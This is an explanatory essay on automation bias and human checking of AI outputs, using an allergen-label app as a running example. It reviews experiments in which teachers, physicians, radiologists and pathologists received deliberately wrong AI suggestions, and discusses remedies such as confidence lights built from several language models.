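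| | Allergen on the ingredient list | Allergen not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT said it was present | 39 | 3 |
| ChatGPT said it was absent | 9 | 1,929 |

ChatGPT was right 99.4% of the time, but a program that answered "absent" to every question would have been right 97.6% of the time. ChatGPT missed 9 of the 48 allergens that were present, a sensitivity of 81%, and about one in 215 of its "absent" answers was wrong.

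With 39 true warnings and 9 misses, overrides reduce the number of false safe answers only if *c* is more than 4.3 times *f*. Suppose that patients correct 20% of the false safe answers and wrongly dismiss 10% of the true warnings. Per 100,000 questions, there are about 455 false safe answers and 1,970 true warnings. The patients correct 91 of the false safe answers but create 197 more by dismissing true warnings, which brings the total to 561, an increase of 23%.

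The 20% and the 10% are assumptions. A catch rate of 20% is not absurdly low, since *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. Other assumptions give other results:

| Misses corrected (*c*) | True warnings loosened (*f*) | False safe answers per 100,000 with free overriding | With tightening only |
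|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 455 | 455 |
| 20% | 10% | 561 | 364 |
| 20% | 2% | 403 | 364 |
| 60% | 10% | 379 | 182 |
| 60% | 25% | 674 | 182 |

In the last row, patients catch most of the errors but still do net harm. If they dismiss more than 23% of true warnings, even catching every miss can't make up for it, because there are only 9 misses to correct for every 39 true warnings.

The bar of 4.3 is uncertain. With only 48 allergens to find, a standard 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 68% to 90%, which puts the bar between 2 and 9. That range is probably too narrow, because it assumes the misses are unrelated, and ChatGPT missed the same substance, cetyl steryl alcohol, in five products.

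### Allowing only tightening

If users may tighten labels but not loosen them, *f* is zero, so overrides can't increase the number of false safe labels, however good or bad the tool is. This is the main argument for tightening-only overrides. With a catch rate of 20%, for example, they reduce the number of false safe labels from 455 to 364.

The drawback is that users may also avoid suitable products. They could catch every false safe label by rejecting everything. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which models how people and software detect errors, rules out that strategy by holding the rate of false alarms fixed. In the cream test, 97,424 of every 100,000 answers are correct statements that an allergen is absent. If patients wrongly reject 1% of those, they turn away 974 suitable creams to avoid 91 unsuitable ones, or nearly 11 for each correction.

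Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the reaction is. A patient who risks an itchy week might count a false "safe" answer as ten times as bad as giving up a suitable cream. The 91 corrections would then be worth about 910 lost creams, slightly fewer than the 974 actually lost. A diner who risks anaphylaxis might use a weight of 1,000, which makes the trade easily worthwhile. But by her standard, a tool whose "safe" answers are wrong one time in 215 should tell her to ask instead of giving those answers at all.

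A ban on loosening also leaves in place the tool's own false alarms, about 152 per 100,000 questions. If patients would otherwise have cleared half of them, the ban means they miss out on another 76 suitable creams, but it prevents 197 new false safe answers. That seems worthwhile even if going without a cream means a week of itching.

The trade-off gets worse as false alarms increase. Software for reading mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer, marks spots that look suspicious. According to the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to read the image before they see the marks, and they must not disregard their own findings because the software didn't mark them. The software can therefore only add suspicions. Radiologists can reject the marks, and in one study they rejected 97.4% of them. If they had to act on every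 mark, they would send many healthy women for further tests.

A complete ban on loosening labels suits a tool with few false alarms and users who can easily choose something else. Where false alarms are common, someone has to be able to clear them, and it should be someone with better evidence than the label, such as a chef who has the recipe.

### Why people miss rare errors

Good software makes few errors, and people are bad at finding things that seldom appear. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

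The same thing seems to happen to experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory, so those seven were visible.

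The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their readings. Evans and colleagues reply that this should have made them less careful, which is plausible but doesn't rule out the effects of other differences.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before answering "present", but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. The shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but the biggest shifts came from small studies, so the published record may exaggerate it. Attention also matters. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind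 wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. A diner gets similar feedback, because each time she eats a dish labeled "no nuts" and feels fine, she has one more reason to trust the next green label.

All this suggests a lower ratio of *c* to *f*. In the cream test, 7% of the warnings were wrong, against 0.5% of the "absent" answers. A patient who used the tool enough would learn that its warnings are sometimes wrong and its "absent" answers almost never are. If rarity has the same effect with labels as with images, it will discourage her from correcting false safe answers more than from dismissing warnings.

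That "if" matters because reading a label is a different task from searching a picture. Research on email offers some support. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a review of research on online deception, holds that attackers have the advantage when attacks are infrequent. But the mammogram results can't provide a value of *c* for an allergen app, because a radiologist examines the evidence itself, while the diner reads a word on a screen.

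The effect is also hard to reduce. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that it persisted when researchers made people wait before answering or showed them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. They had more success adding targets. Their 102 participants looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in a tenth of the ordinary trials, and found more of them when the researchers added 50 trials that ended by revealing whether there was a T and where. For about half the participants, these extra trials were scattered through the task and always contained a T. For the others, they came in a single block halfway through, and only half the trials contained one. Both arrangements helped, with no clear difference between them. In a second experiment with two targets, T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the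 extra trials contained it. By analogy, an app that tested its users with false "no nuts" labels might help them spot nuts but not sesame.

### What a check costs and what the user knows

People also skip checks that don't seem worth the effort. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who reviews AI drafts and wants to lose as little time as possible overall. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to fix, and 600 to deal with if it slips through. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error, so a worker who knows the tool's true error rate stops checking when it is lower than that. Above that rate, he lets through the same share of errors however good the tool is, because he checks less as the tool improves.

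The rate of false safe answers in the cream test, one in 215 or 0.46%, is below that threshold, so a worker in that position would be sensible to accept every safe answer without checking. If the diner needs two minutes to question the waiter and would lose a week to a reaction, then by Lijo's formula she should ask whenever the risk is above about one in 5,000. She should therefore keep checking at much lower risks than the office worker. But the formula assumes that anyone who looks for long enough will find the error, and the diner cannot see ground cashew in a brown sauce however long she looks.

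The formula also assumes that she knows the error rate. Lijo tested the effect of misinforming the checker, using an AI reviewer in place of a person. When told that the drafts were ten times as reliable as they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew their true reliability. This isn't direct evidence about people, but an app that advertises "99.4% accurate" similarly encourages its users to check less, since they may not realise that the figure comes mostly from absent allergens.

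People often skip checks even when they take little effort. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, an experiment on phishing (emails that trick people into giving away passwords or money), participants sought more information for 8% of the phishing emails and 7% of the genuine ones. In one of Kunar's experiments, students who had just judged a mammogram could press a key to see the computer's opinion, and did so in 34% of trials. They asked about equally often whether or not there was cancer. Nobody's health was at stake in either study, but the near-equal rates suggest that people didn't aim their checks at the cases where they were wrong.

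Checking more often does not solve the problem, because a user who checks twice as many labels in the same way doubles both *c* and *f* and leaves their ratio unchanged. For the patients in the cream example, who correct 20% of misses and loosen 10% of true warnings, doubling both rates would double the harm, from 106 extra false safe answers per 100,000 to 212.

The ratio usually improves when the user has information the tool lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined child-welfare call workers whose software sometimes displayed a wrong risk score. They were more likely to override the score when it was badly off, apparently because they had other information about the case. A diner occasionally has such information too, for instance if the same curry made her lips swell last month. But her own experience can also mislead her. She may be tempted to loosen a warning because she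 has eaten the dish there before and was fine, which is a bad reason if the kitchen has since changed its nut powder.

### Two checks on one ingredient list

Two employees who read the same outdated recipe card will miss the same allergen. Similarly, a diner who checks an app against the app's own source will miss any error in that source. Cymek (2024) notes in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that people who check the same thing are rarely independent.

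Suppose an app checks a restaurant's ingredient lists for a diner's allergen, and the diner then reads the same lists herself. Of 1,000 dishes that contain the allergen, 50 have lists that omit it, so neither the app nor the diner can find it there. The app and the diner each overlook the allergen in 10% of the other 950 lists. Either one alone would therefore miss 145 dishes, 50 because the list was faulty and 95 because of a reading error.

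If her mistakes and the app's were unrelated, both would miss only about 21 dishes. In fact both miss about 60, including all 50 with a faulty list and roughly 10 of the rest. She appears to catch 86% of dangers, but she catches only 59% of the ones the app missed, and that lower figure is the *c* in the model. Adding more readers hardly helps, because they would all miss the 50 dishes with a faulty list.

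Now suppose she doesn't read the list and asks the cook instead, who answers from memory and wrongly says "no" 30% of the time. The cook is a worse source than the list, which would mislead her 14.5% of the time. But if his mistakes have nothing to do with the list, he overlooks only 44 of the app's 145 misses, and she is better off asking him than reading. (If he goes to look at the list before answering, she has gained nothing on the 50 faulty ones.)

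In the psoriasis test, ChatGPT failed to recognize cetyl steryl alcohol in five products because the manufacturers had listed it under names such as "cetearyl alcohol", or as two separate alcohols. A patient who looks for "cetyl steryl alcohol" on the tube won't find it either, and will take this as confirmation of ChatGPT's answer. The test also has this kind of limitation, since the researchers used the manufacturers' lists as the truth and couldn't have noticed an allergen that a manufacturer left out.

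Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, shows both what varied checkers can add and where they stop. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors and all of them together caught 93, so they did make partly different mistakes. The seven errors that none of them caught were all omissions, places where he had deleted information. An allergen missing from an ingredient list is an error of that kind. (He didn't count false positives, so the 93 may have come with many needless objections.)

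Checkers can also become dependent by seeing each other's work. In one of Cymek's two experiments, a second inspector saw the marks the first had made on an image and spent significantly less time searching than the first had. The teams still found more targets than people working alone. In the other experiment, where the second inspector saw no marks, there was no sign that either inspector reduced their effort. A diner who has already seen a green label is like the inspector who saw the marks.

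### What the model leaves out

The model counts labels, not reactions. It gives the same weight to a trace of milk as to a spoonful of ground cashew, although the severity of a reaction depends on the dose and the person's sensitivity. If users loosen only warnings about traces they know they can tolerate, *f* overstates the harm. It understates the harm if they loosen warnings on dishes they badly want to eat, because they will then order those dishes.

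The calculation also treats every user as average. An *f* of 10% could mean that everyone dismisses one true warning in ten, or that one person in ten dismisses them all. In the second case, those people would be in far more danger than the average suggests. The calculation also counts a wrongly loosened label on a shared menu only once, however many customers rely on it.

Users also change with experience. A user may check every label for years after one bad reaction, or stop checking after 200 uneventful meals. Either change would alter *c* and *f*, perhaps in opposite directions, and the model can't predict by how much.

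The model gives the ratio that users must beat, but it can't show whether free overriding helps with any real app. With the same cream data, the outcome ranges from 379 to 674 false safe answers, depending on assumptions that nobody has tested on those patients. Researchers need labels known to be falsely safe to measure *c* and warnings known to be true to measure *f*.

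## Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Several teams have given teachers and doctors deliberately wrong labels to test how well they catch the errors. These participants had an advantage over the diner because they could inspect the student's answers, the patient's case or the scan themselves.

### Teachers and a wrong mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to mark one piece of student work each. Every teacher saw an exercise from their own subject, a list stating which of its five parts were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong. It was too harsh for teachers whose exercise had four correct parts and deserved an 8, and too lenient for those whose exercise had one correct part and deserved a 2. The researchers also chose at random whether to tell each teacher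 that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI grading system.

They then measured the distance between each teacher's final mark and the fair one. With the harsh suggestion, the average distance was 1.39 points when the suggestion supposedly came from a colleague and 1.59 when it supposedly came from AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, they estimated that attributing the suggestion to AI increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points, or about 8% to 36%). With the lenient suggestion, the averages were about 1.9 for a colleague and 1.8 for AI, and the difference was not statistically significant.

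Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from one author's university, reports that teachers corrected lenient mistakes at similar rates regardless of the source. That is accurate, but the rates were poor. Every suggestion was three points off, so an average distance of 1.39 points from the fair mark means 46% of the original error remained. With lenient suggestions, 60% to 65% remained. Teachers ended up further from the fair mark when the suggestion was too generous, whoever they thought had made it.

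The lenient result is also imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from 0.63 points less distance with AI to 0.41 points more, so the AI label could have done as much harm with lenient marks as it did with harsh ones. But when the researchers analysed all the teachers together, the effect of the AI label differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

A harsh mark is somewhat like a false alarm, and a lenient mark is somewhat like a false safe label. By this analogy, the AI label made teachers less willing to clear false alarms and had no detectable effect on how they handled false safe labels. The analogy is loose, because an overly generous mark endangers nobody and a teacher may have her own reasons for generosity. Some teachers might also have given the weak exercise a 4 without any suggestion, and the experiment had no group that marked the work unaided. Only the comparison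 between the two sources avoids this problem, because teachers were randomly assigned to a source.

It is less clear why the AI label mattered. Teachers generally rated the AI below a colleague, and most said they didn't want to use it. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou says "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The researchers argue that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, and in their statistical analysis a higher opinion of the AI's ability accounts for most of the effect. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers answered these questions after marking, so some may have been justifying a mark they had just given.

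### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions alongside their usual resources. Half the physicians got the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

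Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. The group with unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average and the group with planted errors 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

If those averages cover all six cases, they understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because three of the cases had sound suggestions in both groups. If both groups did equally well on those three, the group with planted errors must have scored about 62% on the other three and named the right diagnosis in about 62% of them. Even these figures overstate how well the physicians caught errors, because some of them may never have read the wrong suggestions. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted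 ChatGPT.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of bad information rather than of automation, since a doctor who relies on a mistaken colleague or an outdated textbook will also do worse. The trial's design can't rule this out. Under the registered plan, which Akhtar and colleagues (2025) published as *Trust or Verify?*, both groups get ChatGPT and only the errors vary. No group receives the same errors from a human or works without AI.

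Repeating Goulas and colleagues' comparison of teachers with physicians instead would settle whether automation itself adds to the harm of a wrong suggestion. All the physicians would see the same wrong suggestion, randomly attributed to ChatGPT or a colleague. Automation would have contributed to their errors if they did worse with ChatGPT, whereas equally poor results would mean that the bad information was the problem.

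Adding a group that received no suggestions would show how much of the 14 points is harm. The physicians who saw unaltered suggestions may have benefited from them, so the comparison counts the loss of that benefit as well as any harm from the errors. For example, if unaided physicians would have scored 80%, the unaltered suggestions raised scores by about 5 points and the mix of correct and incorrect ones lowered them by about 7.

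Recording what each physician thought before seeing the advice would also help. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) did this in *AI adoption by human experts*, where 372 Danish primary care physicians assessed written cases of urinary tract infection before and after seeing a result. The researchers presented the result as either an AI prediction or an equally accurate dipstick test.

The limited evidence from doctors supports the objection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. The teachers did treat harsh marks differently when they were attributed to AI, but the AI label added only 0.30 points to a distance that was already 1.39 points when the marks were attributed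 to a colleague.

It hardly matters to the diner whether the app misleads her because it is a machine, since a waiter who wrongly says "no nuts" is just as dangerous. The objection matters more when choosing a remedy, because a course on the weaknesses of AI can't do much if people are equally easy to mislead with any confident statement.

### Radiologists and suggested ratings

An earlier experiment found a much larger effect. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed that a newly developed AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were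 wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists | Right rating when the suggestion was right | Right rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is the catch rate, the share of wrong suggestions that the radiologists corrected. The middle column also shows how often they overrode right suggestions, because any wrong rating in those cases must have been an override. The inexperienced radiologists did this about 20% of the time, which is about as often as they corrected wrong suggestions.

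By these percentages, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of the 40 test images correctly, the moderately experienced about 64% and the very experienced about 71%. Accepting every suggestion would have given the right rating for 28 images, or 70%. Only the most experienced group did better than the tool, and only slightly, even though the tool was wrong 30% of the time.

The 60-percentage-point gap in the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy may be only partly due to the wrong suggestions. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists reading without AI. The 12 images with wrong suggestions may have been harder, and the right suggestions may have raised accuracy on the other 28. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated half of the 12 images correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered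 their accuracy on those images by about 30 points.

A smaller experiment that Sánchez reviews does include an unaided comparison, and it tests the error most like a false safe label. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The AI had displayed nothing false on these images, but the readers apparently took the lack of a prompt as reassurance, much as a diner might assume a dangerous dish is safe because a menu filter left it on the list. However, the sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

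### Pathologists who judged before seeing the AI

Errors did much less damage, at least by the usual measure, in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with estimates from a working AI. The researchers did not add deliberate errors because the AI already made enough mistakes.

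One common method of DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. Of the 560 assessments with AI, 38 (7%) went from right to wrong after a wrong AI estimate, and 29 (5%) went from wrong to right after a correct AI estimate. The 7% is within the range of 6% to 11% that the researchers cite from earlier medical studies.

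By this count, agreeing with the AI did slightly more harm than good, but the estimates became more accurate. The average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown.

The two results are compatible because the experts tended to compromise. In the researchers' statistical model, the final estimate gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's own earlier figure and 0.44 to the AI's. Suppose an image contains 24% tumour cells, the expert first says 15%, and the AI says 40%. With those weights she ends up at about 26%, which is much closer to the truth but on the wrong side of the line. A compromise that is harmless in an estimate can be dangerous once someone has to turn the estimate into a label, such as "nut-free", that is either right or wrong.

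The 7% also needs careful reading, because it is not the share of AI errors that experts accepted. The 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right, and all those in which the expert had been wrong from the start. Suppose that the AI was on the wrong side of the line for five of the 20 images, which makes 140 assessments, and that the experts had initially been right in 100 of these. The same 38 changes would then mean that experts abandoned a right answer 38% of the time when the AI contradicted it. (The 140 and the 100 are invented.)

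Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who estimate the same image twice often give two different answers, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens.

There were 19 of these changes in the 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 in the 280 without it. The average error in these cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With so few cases, neither comparison is conclusive. Across all assessments, however, experts relied more on the AI when they were short of time.

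These experts moved to the AI's side of the line in only 67 assessments, and Rosbach and colleagues describe them as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first view, even when the suggestions were correct. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, also found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. People can follow too much wrong advice and too little correct advice at the same time, so a general warning to trust the software less would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

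In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, participants who could adjust an algorithm's recommendations intervened less on the least accurate ones. The child-welfare call workers discussed earlier did better at catching the worst errors, but they had other information about the family. Without such information, a very wrong recommendation may look no different from a good one.

### Whether expertise and training help

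More experienced radiologists caught more of the wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, though they still missed more than half. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathology experts also relied less on the AI. They measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate completely). Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, so an expert with more than 15 years of experience would score about 0.18 lower than one with less than five.

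*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an even clearer pattern with false alarms. Nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without AI. When the AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scans "unremarkable" 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings, so the lack of change among very experienced readers may be partly luck.

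The teachers don't fit this pattern. The effect of the AI label on harsh marks did not vary significantly with teaching experience. It was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that the people promoting AI in schools "may be the least likely to catch its errors". That claim goes further than the data, and Goulas and colleagues urge caution about the differences between groups because some of the confidence intervals overlap.

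Expertise also did not help in an experiment reported by the website DHInsights, in which an AI classified patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. In one version, patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment. The doctors did not notice that it was useless, and their results closely resembled those of lay people in an earlier study.

A plausible explanation is that expertise protects people only when it helps them read the evidence better than the label does. Years of looking at scans provide that kind of help, but teaching experience adds little when a list already shows which answers are correct, and medical training may not make it easier to spot a pattern in recovery rates. Someone who has lived with a nut allergy for 20 years is an expert on her own reactions and may know that many curries contain ground cashew. That knowledge gives her a good reason to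 ask about a particular curry, but it doesn't help her see whether there is cashew in it.

Confidence is a poor guide for people checking an automated label. The pathology experts were more confident with AI than without it (3.6 against 3.3 on a five-point scale). Those who were confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt confident while using it relied on it more. A diner who feels certain about a dish while looking at a green label should consider how certain she was before opening the app.

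The effect of training is harder to judge. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all completed the 20-hour course and still did worse with wrong suggestions, so the course did not solve the problem. But as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done just as badly or far worse. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI (2026)*, a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, notes that little research still exists on automation bias at that stage of training. Researchers including Sheikh and Alizai went on to test a behavioural nudge on 72 AI-trained physicians, one of several attempts to make wrong output easier to catch.

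### Why the rates differ so much

The main experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect a catch rate:

| Experiment | Wrong outputs | Own judgment first? | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | The only one shown | No | Distance from the fair mark |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6, in one group | Not required | Points lost on a scoring scheme |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40, after 10 right ones | No | Any rating other than the right one |
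| Rosbach and colleagues | The AI's own errors | Yes, two weeks earlier | A change from right to wrong across the 25% line |

The share of wrong suggestions affects both how much accuracy is lost at a given catch rate and the catch rate itself. The inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time when 30% of the suggestions were wrong. If 2% had been wrong and the radiologists had reacted in the same way to each suggestion, they would have been right 78.5% of the time, and the problem would barely have shown in the average. But they would probably have missed a larger share of the errors, because rare errors are easier to miss. The 30% error rate that Dratsch and colleagues used therefore exaggerates the overall loss of accuracy and may well understate how often a radiologist would miss any given error in practice.

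The order of the suggestions probably matters too. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one, which gave them a reason to trust the product. The teachers saw only one mark, so they had no earlier marks on which to base that trust.

Difficulty explains only some of the variation. Rating a mammogram takes skill, and reasonable experts can disagree about the category. The teachers only had to count the correct parts and multiply by two, yet their average mark remained well short of the fair one. Goulas and colleagues chose this easy task so that they would not confuse reluctance to overrule the suggestion with uncertainty about the right answer. In ordinary marking, where nobody supplies a list, teachers might rely on the AI more because they are unsure, or might think harder for themselves.

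People who judge first already have an answer to defend, which may be one reason the pathology experts so rarely changed their answers. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. A radiologist can always look at the scan before seeing the AI's suggestion, but the diner has no equivalent first look because her unaided judgment of a brown sauce would be a guess.

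An average correction doesn't show how many people corrected the label. An average distance of 1.39 points from the fair mark could mean that every teacher corrected about half the error. It could equally mean that about half the teachers corrected it fully and the rest left the 5 unchanged. The difference matters for a label such as "no nuts" in an allergen app, which can't be half-corrected. If half the users correct it, only that half is safe.

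Qazi and colleagues gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. A physician could therefore accept the planted diagnosis and still earn much of the score, or reject it and lose points for a weak explanation. In the mammography experiment, a radiologist who saw that a suggestion was wrong but chose another wrong category counted the same as one who accepted it. A diner who doubts a label may not need to work out the correct one, because declining the dish can be enough to avoid harm.

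### What the experimental setting changes

The physicians in Pakistan worked from written cases, so they couldn't examine the patient, order a test, or ask about a symptom that the case left out. In a clinic, any of these might expose a wrong suggestion. But clinics also bring interruptions, a queue of patients, and pressure to agree with a system that the hospital has paid for, all of which could lower the catch rate.

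Errors that researchers invent may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Goulas and colleagues therefore checked their wrong marks against the kinds of mistake that ChatGPT-4o makes when it marks work. Rosbach and colleagues avoided the problem by using a real AI, but they could not choose where it would fail and had only 38 harmful changes to analyse. Planting errors lets researchers study more failures and choose which kind.

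The answers also had few consequences. Completing the teachers' survey earned a charity €0.50, and no student received the mark. A teacher might take more care over a real student's work, or less when she has 30 more exercises to mark that evening. The diner has far more at stake and may check more often than any of these participants did.

The experiments were also short. In the table's planted-error studies, the longest series of suggestions covered 50 mammograms, and the teachers saw only one mark. Someone who uses an allergen app twice a week will see about 100 labels in a year. If one "safe" label in 215 is wrong, as in the psoriasis test, she could use the app for two years before she sees her first false one, and by then she will be used to believing it.

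## Experiments on making wrong labels easier to catch

Designers can try to help users at several steps between a wrong label and its correction. They can add warning lights to flag doubtful labels, explanations for users to check, and forced pauses to make users think before accepting an answer. Employers can also plant errors in daily work to test whether staff still notice them. These measures succeed only if people reject more wrong labels without rejecting more right ones.

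### A traffic light for doubtful suggestions

Qazi and colleagues found in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* that planted errors lowered scores by 14 percentage points. They then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the suggestions. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of each suggestion, shown as a number and a red, orange or green light. The group with the ratings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

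According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the suggestion, and the average rating sets the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% average 75%, so the light is red. If the third rating were 70%, the average would be 85% and the light would be orange. With the first two ratings unchanged, the third would turn the light red only if it were below 55%.

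As in the first trial, the score doesn't show how many wrong suggestions the physicians caught, because other parts of their answers also count toward it. If the score covers all six cases and the light didn't affect scores on the three with sound suggestions, the gain on the three with wrong suggestions was about 15 points. If the light also led physicians to reject some sound suggestions, the gain on the cases with wrong suggestions was larger, but lower scores on the other cases offset part of it.

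The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure, since the same physicians saw both. A third group shown only the accuracy figure would show whether a general reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes is enough. The reminder would take less computation because it is a single line of text, whereas the light requires running three models on every suggestion.

### When the raters share the mistake

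If all three models are 95% confident in a wrong diagnosis, the light is orange, as it would be for a correct one with the same ratings. A physician who doubted the diagnosis might take the light as a second opinion and accept it.

The trial probably understates this danger. Researchers wrote the errors, so the rating models had no particular tendency to rate them as correct. When ChatGPT-5.1 itself makes a mistake, GPT-5.1 is also one of the three raters and may well approve its own answer.

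Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far language models share errors when they judge other models' answers. Among ten judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21, which made the ten worth only about 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the same result:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

With the same correlation, three raters would be equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.21), or about 2.1, independent raters. That is an average over all their judgments, and when all three make the same mistake, they are equivalent to only one.

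Choosing more accurate raters may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Using a different kind of model may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model.

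In an allergen app, raters that worked from the same photograph would all be likely to miss allergens it doesn't show. Adding one rater that read the restaurant's ingredient list would help more than adding two more models that looked at the photograph.

### Showing uncertainty

A tool can also show how uncertain its output is. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an arbitrary score sways people who receive no such warning, using 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on the predicted chance of admission. The researchers had built two models from slightly different historical data. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, and the researchers randomly chose which model's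 score the officers saw.

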